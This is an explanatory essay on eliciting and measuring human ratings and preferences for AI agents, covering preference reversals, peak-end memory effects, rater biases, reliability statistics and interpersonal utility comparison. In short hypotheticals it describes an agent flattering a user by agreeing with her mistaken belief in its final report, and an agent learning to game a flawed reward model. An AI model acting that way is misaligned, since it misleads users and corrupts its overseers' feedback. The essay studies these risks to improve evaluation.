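In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. About an hour later, they imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the 173, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, by asking more for the long shot. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

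Two further experiments asked for the most people would pay to play a bet, and let people play for real money.

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price, imaginary | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying price, imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling price, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of choices that bet received. If carelessness alone caused the reversals, they should be about equally common in both directions. Careful thought didn't remove the effect in the real-money experiment, where people saw each bet three times and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later replicated the effect with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

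They explain this as a kind of anchoring. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. A choice has no such starting point, so people give other features more weight. In the experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible loss affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible win affected only their prices.

Such a pattern can cost money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded, a student preferred a safe bet to a long shot but valued the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The interviewer walked him through a series of trades in which he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 401 points. He would then be 149 points poorer with neither bet, and willing to repeat the trades. He saw the problem but still didn't want to play the long shot, and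 he didn't think 399 points was an honest price for the long shot.

Suppose one travel agent saves its user $40 in 99% of bookings and costs her $10 extra in the rest, while another saves her $160 in 33% of bookings and costs her $20 extra in the rest. If she answers like the students, she will choose the more reliable agent but put a higher price on the riskier one. A developer who trains on separate prices may then produce an agent that takes risks its users wouldn't choose. CardinalPrefs, the dataset of payments for better chatbot answers, avoids an outright contradiction because labellers chose an answer before pricing the improvement. The prices might still give too much weight to large possible gains.

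*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* found that people remained inconsistent even when they could compare the bets while pricing them. It is safer to ask about the decision the developer faces. If users will have to pick one of two agents, the developer should ask them to pick. Scores from 0 to 10 are probably less of a problem than prices, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on its probabilities.

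### Do ratings and choices disagree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report a much larger conflict between ratings and choices. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single chatbot answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and choices matched for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agree | 40.6% |
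| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the conflict involves ties, which are common when people give whole-number scores to fairly similar answers. Outright reversals occurred in 14.2% of pairs.

Even those may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also tested how well people agree when all of them make choices, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one of the two judgements was a tie. One annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, the ratings and choices agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. In Wang and colleagues' data, where the same people gave both scores and choices, the two mostly agreed.

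Bansal and colleagues give one example of a possible format effect. People who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the dense answer alone marked it down for ignoring the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters scoring denser answers higher but preferring accurate ones in comparisons, so it's unclear which format favours density.

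The format mattered more when they evaluated finished systems. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. People then compared the picks with the answers of an older OpenAI model. The gains in win rate over an answer chosen at random were:

| How people judged the answers | Picked by the ratings model | Picked by the choices model |
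|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices looked twice as good when people evaluated the results by choosing, but this advantage disappeared when they gave ratings instead. A developer who tests in only one format could easily credit the training method with an advantage that depends on the format.

### Alone or side by side

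Someone who rates one answer without seeing others may not know what a better one would look like. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that this can change which option people value more. In one study, people set salaries for two job candidates. One had written many more programs in the required language, and the other had better grades. People who saw only one candidate could tell that the grades were good but had little idea whether the number of programs was high, so they offered more to the candidate with better grades. People who saw both candidates could easily see the difference in experience, and they offered more to the one who had written more programs.

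*Choice Bracketing revisited*, a preregistered replication, reproduced only part of this result. The gap between the candidates was moderate when people judged them separately (0.47 standard deviations) but almost zero when people judged them together (0.05). The candidates' ranking didn't reverse, and the reversal in Hsee's original data hadn't been statistically significant.

Full reversals do occur elsewhere. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people said how likely they were to buy candy from students raising money. People who saw two students together were more willing to buy from the one farther from the fundraising goal (5.90 against 4.73 on average). Among people who saw only one student, those who saw the one closer to the goal were more willing to buy (5.78 against 5.33).

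*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* explains that the features people can judge without a comparison are often qualitative, while those that need one are nearly always quantities. Raters can easily judge an agent's rudeness on its own, but they may not know whether opening 40 customer records to book a trip is normal. That number looks alarming next to a run that opened three. A polite agent that opened 40 records could therefore score higher than a curt one that opened three when raters see each run separately, but lower when they see both together. None of these experiments used agent runs, but the same reasoning should apply wherever raters don't know what is typical.

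Showing action sequences side by side helps people judge quantities such as the number of records a run opens. People who compare options also take longer and rely less on their feelings. A developer could get some of the benefit of comparison by adding a reference figure, such as the number of records a typical run opens. But comparison can also make people care about trivial differences that no user would notice in a single answer.

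AI judges have this weakness too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the worse answer superficial features that the judge favored. This reversed about 35% of the judge's choices when it compared two answers directly, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scoring each answer separately. Side-by-side display therefore helps when raters lack a reference point, but it is a poor choice when an agent can win by looking slightly more polished.

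### Mild endings and long runs

People usually score a whole run after watching or reading it, so their scores depend on what they remember. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked people to put a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. A significant majority chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

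According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment. Its length has little influence, which psychologists call duration neglect. *From Experience to Memory* describes the first direct test, in which viewers moved a slider to show how they felt during short film clips and rated each clip as a whole afterwards. A combination of the peak and the end predicted the final rating best. In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients' memories of painful medical procedures.

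Suppose two agents mistakenly email a confidential itinerary to outsiders, never to the same person twice. The rater wants as few people as possible to receive it, so the total is what matters to her. If her memory follows the peak-end rule, the two runs look like this:

| | Outsiders emailed at each step | Total | Average of worst and last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
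| Long run | 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 21 | 5 |

If she subtracts the last column from 10, the short run scores 2 and the long run scores 5, even though the long run leaked the itinerary to six more people. A reward model that adds up rewards for single steps can fit her scores only if it gives the last two steps a combined reward of +3. An agent trained on that model would learn to follow a large leak with a few smaller ones.

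This example assumes that a rater remembers someone else's mistakes the way people remember their own pain. The evidence for the peak-end rule comes mostly from people's own experiences, and the rule has limits even there. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people did a demanding mental task, and their peak, final and average effort all predicted their memory of it, but their total effort did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews studies in which the effect faded after three to seven weeks. Raters answer within minutes, so this fading won't protect them. But the same review cites research on ordinary days, in which people largely ignored the end, and the duration-weighted average best predicted their judgements. Reading an agent's log is probably more like living through an ordinary day than enduring cold water.

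Lambert describes the opposite bias in written answers, where the beginning has too much influence, so we can't assume that a rater who reads a long log will overweight its ending. She may also have good reason to give the ending more weight. The last state of the Lisbon booking is the trip the user will take, so a run that ends well may be better. The leak is different because the later emails don't undo the earlier ones.

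*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that annotators may neglect cumulative effects and proposes correcting for biases during training. A more direct remedy is to have raters score each step as it happens. The developer must then calculate the total from the step scores, because scoring the steps doesn't seem to improve a rater's overall judgement. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that people in the film experiment gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated the clip moment by moment. For harms that add up, the developer could also show a running count on the screen, so that the rater sees 15 and 21 when she gives her score.

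### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters can also reward an answer for how it looks. Length is the best-known example, but its effect varies. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the AI judges preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons, a utility gap of only 0.15 under the Bradley–Terry model. Some of that gap may reflect real usefulness, since longer answers can contain more useful information.

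Confidence may be more dangerous because it can hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had language models write answers with varying assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of how many errors an answer contained. Their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual mistakes. The models were much weaker than current ones, but the finding is about the people who read the answers. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

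People may also favour answers that match their own beliefs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests this psychological tendency among raters as a possible reason why reward models favour flattery, but doesn't measure it. An agent could exploit the same tendency in its final report. If a user had said that she expected the cheapest fare to be refundable, a report that agreed with her might please her more than one that corrected her.

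*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends controlling for length when developers compare models, and using fact-checks or experts to deal with confident errors. The simplest way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length, but this excludes cases where the extra detail was useful. Developers can also hide style from raters by rewriting every report in the same plain voice before scoring. This should reduce the advantage of a confident tone, but the rewrite could drop a warning or make a vague claim sound definite, so a second person would need to check the rewritten reports against the logs.

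## Consistency, agreement and validity of the scores

If the same Lisbon booking can get a 5 on one form and a 7 on another, a developer needs to know how large such shifts are compared with the real differences between runs. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If a rater scores every booking by the politeness of the agent's last message, her scores may be perfectly reliable, but they are not a valid measure of how good the trip is.

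### Agreement and chance

One way to check a rater's consistency is to show her the same run twice, as Yu and colleagues did with their robot clips. This detects random variation in her scores, but it misses any mistake she makes both times, and she will look more consistent than she is if she remembers her first answer. Weak preferences are the least repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

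Developers can also have two people rate the same runs and count how often they agree. That percentage hides how much of the agreement is luck. Two raters who each pass 90% of bookings at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. (Fleiss' kappa is for more than two raters.) If the two raters agree on 89% of bookings, κ is (0.89 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.39. If they each pass only half the bookings, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 89% gives a κ of 0.78. Kappa can therefore be low even when raters rarely disagree. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time but kappa was 0. It's best to report kappa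 together with the percentage agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some runs, and it can treat a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 and a 9. But readers can't tell from a single alpha value how much smaller it was assumed to be. If the developer uses squared differences, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, which makes sense only if the scores are cardinal.

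The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the runs. If those differences have a variance of 4 and everything else has a variance of 6, the ICC is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. The ICC depends on how varied the runs are, which the figure alone doesn't show. If a few disastrous bookings raised the variance between runs to 14, the ICC would rise to 0.7 even though nobody had rated more carefully. *Validation and Preference-Based Scoring of the York Binaural Hearing-Related Quality of Life* uses common labels for the ICC: poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that.

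### What more raters can fix

Averaging several people's scores makes them more reliable. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.4 and five raters, R = 2/2.6, or about 0.77. The formula follows from the variances in the ICC example. Averaging five independent raters leaves the variance between runs at 4 but divides the remaining variance by five, from 6 to 1.2, so the variance between runs is 4/5.2 of the total, or about 0.77.

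Some papers report only the reliability of the averaged scores, which can hide how noisy each rater was. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the ICC of their averaged scores was 0.996, as the formula predicts. These annotators were each very reliable, but nine raters with an individual reliability of only 0.5 would still have an averaged ICC of 0.9. A developer who then collected one score per run from such raters would get scores with a reliability of 0.5.

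Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that of the variance of 4 between runs, 3 comes from the quality of the trip and 1 from the agent's confident tone, which impresses every rater equally. With enough raters, reliability approaches 1, but a quarter of the variation in the average score still comes from tone. This problem can be worse with AI judges. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than people when repeating judgements of 50 research articles, but the paper warns that a model this consistent may be repeating the same bias every time.

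### One person, two scores

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether raters have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their answers. They looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

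The researchers used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treated requests with similar embeddings as similar. They then checked whether the same person's scores for two similar requests differed by 15 points or more. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Some people gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

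But both percentages include many score differences that were probably justified. In PRISM, the requests were identical in nearly all of the 136 pairs, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers included. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and found differences of 15 points or more in 54.9% of them.

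The PluriHarms figure has a worse problem. All 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected people to score four of those pairs differently. In one, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The appendix counts a person as consistent on such a pair if she scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. By my calculation from its percentages, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are of this kind. (The main text defines consistency differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.)

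The remaining three pairs meant the same thing, in the opinion of the one researcher who classified them. On these pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app and 24.2% for the reactor requests. The average scores for the two app questions were only 1.1 points apart, so people's inconsistencies mostly cancelled out. But the first reactor request scored 14.9 points higher on average than the second, and adding raters wouldn't remove that gap.

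### Four explanations for an inconsistent score

To find out why people were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | What the rater does | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers because someone asked | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
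| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer or the task | A chatbot that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

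The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Rewriting the question may help someone who can't decide whether a neutral answer is balanced or evasive, but it won't give a strong preference to someone who cares little which greeting an AI uses.

It's much less clear that the researchers can tell the types apart. They didn't interview the raters, and inferred each type largely from the content. If they couldn't think of a plausible preference about an exchange, they generally called the scores a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that class. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence for their classification, but that reasoning is partly circular, because they used the content to classify the cases. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no preference, misunderstood the scale, or compared the greeting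 with the rest of the conversation.

We also can't tell from the 44 cases how common each type is in ordinary ratings, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. A rater who always gives greetings a 50 may also have no preference about them.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens to the combined scores when they remove inconsistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

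inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected if she had scored randomly chosen requests

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The paper's main result is that dropping the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

However, this ratio measures something different from having a rater score the same request twice. Suppose one rater gives a harm score of 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address, while another gives both 90. If their scores vary equally overall, the second rater looks more consistent on privacy, although the first may only have noticed that one request was harmless. The second rater is also harsher, so the link between consistency and harshness could come partly from how the researchers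 measured consistency.

The flips are also hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote. They report in the appendix that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't explain there how these counts produce 18.6%. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, while 28, the sum of the two counts, would be 18.6% of about 150, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two. Some verdicts would probably flip even if the researchers dropped raters at random, because a five-person majority is unstable when opinion is nearly even.

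Nobody has shown that filtering raters this way leads to a better reward model, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering could make the model worse by removing the people who draw fine distinctions.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that developers can already model noise by giving each rater her own error rate. They reply that a single noise model can't distinguish a person with no view from one whose view depends on the wording. This is fair, but it helps only if developers can tell the two apart in practice. Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings. They reply that some errors point in the same direction. The pair of reactor requests supports this better than the inconsistency ratio does, but it is only one pair.

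The paper argues that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remained among raters who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. Carelessness could still explain some of them, since people who pass a check may lose concentration later. Screening raters by background wouldn't help much, because age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were.

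Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers train on results that a program can check, but they expect people's judgements to remain important for safety and personalisation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they harm the resulting models.

Their most practical reply is about cost. Repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't remember their first answer. Even a developer who doubts the four types would learn from the repeats how reliable the scores are.

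### Experts judging professional work

Inconsistency about greetings might matter little if experts agreed about serious work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare deliverables such as reports, spreadsheets and slides from AI models with a human expert's version, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. If H is 1 when a grader prefers the model's work, 0 when she prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie, the agreement between two graders is

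1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Average agreement between graders was 70.8%. Chance agreement under this formula is at least 50%, the rate for two graders who tossed coins, so a chance-corrected figure is at most (0.708 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't calculate one because they considered kappa and alpha less suitable for ordered scores with ties, though weighted versions of both can handle such scores.

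They also found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Part of this higher agreement is again due to chance. If two graders each prefer the human's work in 90% of comparisons, they will agree on 82% of comparisons even if each chooses at random which 10% go to the model.

Three experts graded each deliverable. A single grader's reliability was 0.42, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of three grades has a reliability of about 0.68. This is too low to trust every verdict on an individual deliverable, but a model's win rate over 220 tasks is much more precise because it averages many more judgements.

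### Experts judging agent runs

People agree more about whether an agent finished its task. Six researchers who specialise in web agents labelled runs for *AgentRewardBench*. Nine graduate students labelled runs for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), and ten for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers agents that work across several computer applications.

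Other benchmarks collect more detailed judgments. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people decided whether each action served the user's task and, if not, what kind of deviation it was. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people recorded which subgoal each step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the agent made progress toward it or completed it. In *ATBench* (2026), three computer-science students diagnosed 50 unsafe runs.

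| Benchmark | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | Did the web agent succeed? | 89.3% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the phone agent succeed? | 88.4% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the agent complete the whole task? | 89.2–98.6% (κ = 0.77–0.88) |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Is this action on task? | κ = 0.84 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Subgoal, feasibility, progress and completion | κ = 0.85–0.99 |
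| *ATBench* | Where did the risk come from? | 82–86% |
| *ATBench* | How did the agent fail? | 60–72% |
| *ATBench* | What harm could result? | 80–88% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. *AgentRewardBench* had a second person label only one agent's runs on one of its five sets of tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* compares annotators with a reviewer, and *ATBench* compares each student with the final, audited labels. Still, most of these figures are well above chance. About half of the phone agents' runs succeeded, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

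The weakest result concerns how the agent failed, which a developer needs to know to reward or penalise particular steps. This result is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that a software engineer often marked the wrong step as the first mistake in a failed run.

Raters agree more easily when the rules are clear. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses the same agreement formula as *GDPval*, but its raters agreed 99.8% of the time. They checked specific facts, such as whether a calculated value was within tolerance or a required field was present, instead of choosing the better of two reports. Such a checklist doesn't settle which report is better, because whoever writes it has to decide what to include and how much each item counts, and the agreement figure doesn't test those decisions.

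Rules can also settle questions that reasonable people disagree about. *OSReward* counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it during the run. By that standard, the agent that booked the right Lisbon trip without checking the dates might fail, although its user would be happy. Three people labelled each run independently, and the labelling, review and rechecking of hard cases took about 800 hours.

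High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs labeled as successes in *AgentRewardBench* and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find a desktop screenshot but chose one from a phone. The recheck relied on one expert, who may have been stricter than the original annotators.

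Nearly all these figures are for yes-or-no questions or categories. They show that experts can often agree on whether a booking succeeded, but not that they would agree on whether it deserves a 6 or an 8.

### Lessons from health economics

Health economists have been measuring utilities for much longer, and individual answers are still noisy. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a series of standard gambles after three to four weeks. The ICC was 0.667, which is moderate, and six people reversed the order of the two worst health states. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, answers were only weakly consistent between the two surveys, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 across rating scales, time trade-offs and standard gambles. No method was clearly better.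 The correlation used counts ties against agreement, so it may somewhat understate how stable the answers were.

Group averages are much more stable than individual scores. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* asked people twice about the loss of utility from 36 levels of health problems. Individual answers had poor reliability for 23 of the levels, but the average loss was about 0.08 both times, and the group's figures for specific problems changed by only 0.004 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this when people's errors are mostly independent. This stability helps anyone who wants one set of values for a whole population, but not a developer who trains on a single person's score for each run.

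Questionnaires about people's own health can be much more reliable. In *The generic version of China Health Related Outcomes Measures (CHROME-G)*, two established questionnaires, the EQ-5D-5L and SF-6Dv2, had ICCs of 0.994 and 0.971 when 378 people filled them in again. People only report how much pain they have or how well they can walk, which is easier than saying what risk of death they would accept to improve their health. Researchers then convert the answers into a utility with a fixed table.

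A developer could divide the work in the same way. Raters would report what the agent did, including whether the dates matched and how many customer records it opened. A separate, larger group would answer trade-off questions to set a weight for each fact. The raters' reports should be fairly reliable, and averaging the larger group's answers could remove much of the noise in the weights. The method would miss any fact the raters weren't asked to report.

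### Do the scores predict anything?

Reliability limits validity because, apart from sampling error, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, their correlation with what users later choose can be at most 0.63. For the average of five such raters' scores, the limit is 0.88. If scores predict choices poorly, a developer should first check whether the scores are too noisy.

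Even perfectly repeatable scores can measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater could score consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, but interviewing raters about how they understood the question might.

A basic test of validity is whether a score separates groups that ought to differ. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) applied this test to GAUGE, a benchmark that grades financial models built by AI agents. Fifty-five people did the same tasks under the same conditions as the agents. Senior analysts scored 88.3 on average, junior analysts 66.0 and students 43.2, while the best agent scored 53.4. Seniors led juniors by about 30 points on the part of the score that covers judgement and by 7 on the more mechanical part, as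 one would hope if the score measures expertise. Passing this test is only a minimum, because a score for neat formatting might also put seniors above students, and it would be a bad score to train an agent on.

People's judgements don't always predict what will help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), users chose which of several plans for answering a question looked most helpful, but then had to follow a plan picked at random. They were no more accurate or faster when they happened to get the plan they had chosen. So their choices failed to predict what would help them personally, as well as what would help the average user. Superficial features of the plans had misled them. The less helpful plans were still valid, though, so people might do better at rejecting a plan that can't work.

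Whitfill and Slocum's study is more encouraging. The payments people stated for single answers usually pointed to the model they preferred overall. But both judgements came from the same labelling task, so the study doesn't test what people choose later. Liang and colleagues' study comes closer to such a test. Shoppers' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same and did not predict the gap in later ratings and return rates.

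For the Lisbon agent, a developer could ask users to score several bookings by two agents and, a month later, let them choose which agent to keep. If the scores are valid, users should mostly keep the agent they scored higher. The developer should also ask users whether they are glad they used that agent, because people sometimes keep using a product they wish they had never started using.

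## Putting several people's scores on one scale

Even if each rater's scores are consistent and predict her own choices, a developer can't simply average them across raters. Suppose Carla and David score the same three Lisbon bookings:

| | Wrong hotel | Late arrival | Flawless trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| David | 1 | 5 | 9 |

They rank the bookings the same way, but David's gaps are four times as wide. He may care four times as much about the differences, or he may just use more of the scale, and the six numbers fit both explanations.

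### Three corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's mean. Carla's scores become −1, 0 and 1, and David's become −4, 0 and 4. This removes differences in generosity, but it assumes the raters saw equally good runs on average. If Carla scored only last month's agent and David only this month's better one, subtracting the means erases the improvement.

Many developers also divide by each rater's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out her scores are. Carla and David then both have scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This correction is right if David only uses more of the scale, but if he really cares more than Carla, it removes that difference.

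*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the method without relying on a measure of how much people care. It argues that equalising the variance of people's utilities is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". This is a principle of fairness, like one vote per person, and a developer who wants the largest total benefit may not accept it.

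Dividing by the spread can also distort the comparison when raters see different runs. Suppose Carla gives 7 and 8 to two bookings that differ only in the seat, while David gives 8 to a good booking and 0 to one that leaked customer records. After the correction, both raters have scores of −1 and 1, so the better seat counts as much as avoiding the leak. Having everyone score a shared set of runs, and calculating the means and spreads from that set alone, avoids this. The shared set needs to be fairly large, because a standard deviation estimated from five scores is typically off by about 35% (if the scores follow a bell curve), and one from fifty scores by about 10%.

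A threshold model instead estimates where each rater draws the lines between scores. It gives run i a quality qᵢ and rater j a threshold tⱼₖ for each score k:

P(rater j gives run i at least k) = σ(qᵢ − tⱼₖ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a booking has a quality of 1.5, and the threshold for a 7 is 1 for a lenient rater and 2 for a strict one. The probability that the booking gets at least a 7 is 62% from the lenient rater and 38% from the strict one. The model can therefore treat a 7 from the lenient rater and a 6 from the strict one as signs of the same quality. Unlike the other two corrections, it also allows the steps of the scale to be unequal.

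However, the model assumes a run has the same quality for everybody. If Carla likes an agent that checks with her before each purchase and David finds it annoying, the model treats their disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. None of the three corrections can measure how much more David cares than Carla, because scores alone don't contain that information.

### Can anyone compare two people's utilities?

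The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that no evidence could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. We can find out whether someone prefers bread or beer by asking him or watching what he buys. But asking can't settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than someone else gets from £2,000, since each may claim to get more. Robbins thought the comparisons people make every day relied on conventions. He imagined a man who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as others did, and said we couldn't prove the man wrong even if we found his claim hateful.

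Robbins wanted people to go on comparing utility between individuals, though economists often cite him as having banned such comparisons. In a 1938 comment, which Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length, he accepted the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, but insisted that its justification was more ethical than scientific. By that standard, a developer who divides each person's scores by their spread has made an ethical choice, even if it looks like routine data cleaning.

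John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, was more optimistic. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most, and can make a reasonable guess from what he knows of their tastes and backgrounds. Harsanyi expected such guesses to be badly wrong sometimes, particularly about people from very different cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He accepted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure other people get from abstract art that you don't enjoy yourself.

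Harsanyi also distinguished comparing how much people gain from comparing how well off they are. To add up utilities, we need to know whether Carla would gain more than David from a change, but not which of them is better off to begin with. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges a society by its worst-off members, requires knowing who is worse off, but not who would gain more. So a developer who wants the highest average utility needs a common unit for all raters, while one who wants to protect the least satisfied user needs to compare how satisfied users are.

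A theorem of Harsanyi's seems to justify adding people's utilities. Greaves sets out its assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that each person's ranking of lotteries and the overall ranking all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking places it at least as high, and strictly higher if at least one person strictly prefers it. Given these assumptions, the overall ranking can be represented as a sum of people's utilities, but only if we choose the right unit for each person. The theorem is a reason to add Carla's and David's utilities once they are in the same unit, but it doesn't show how to convert them to that unit.

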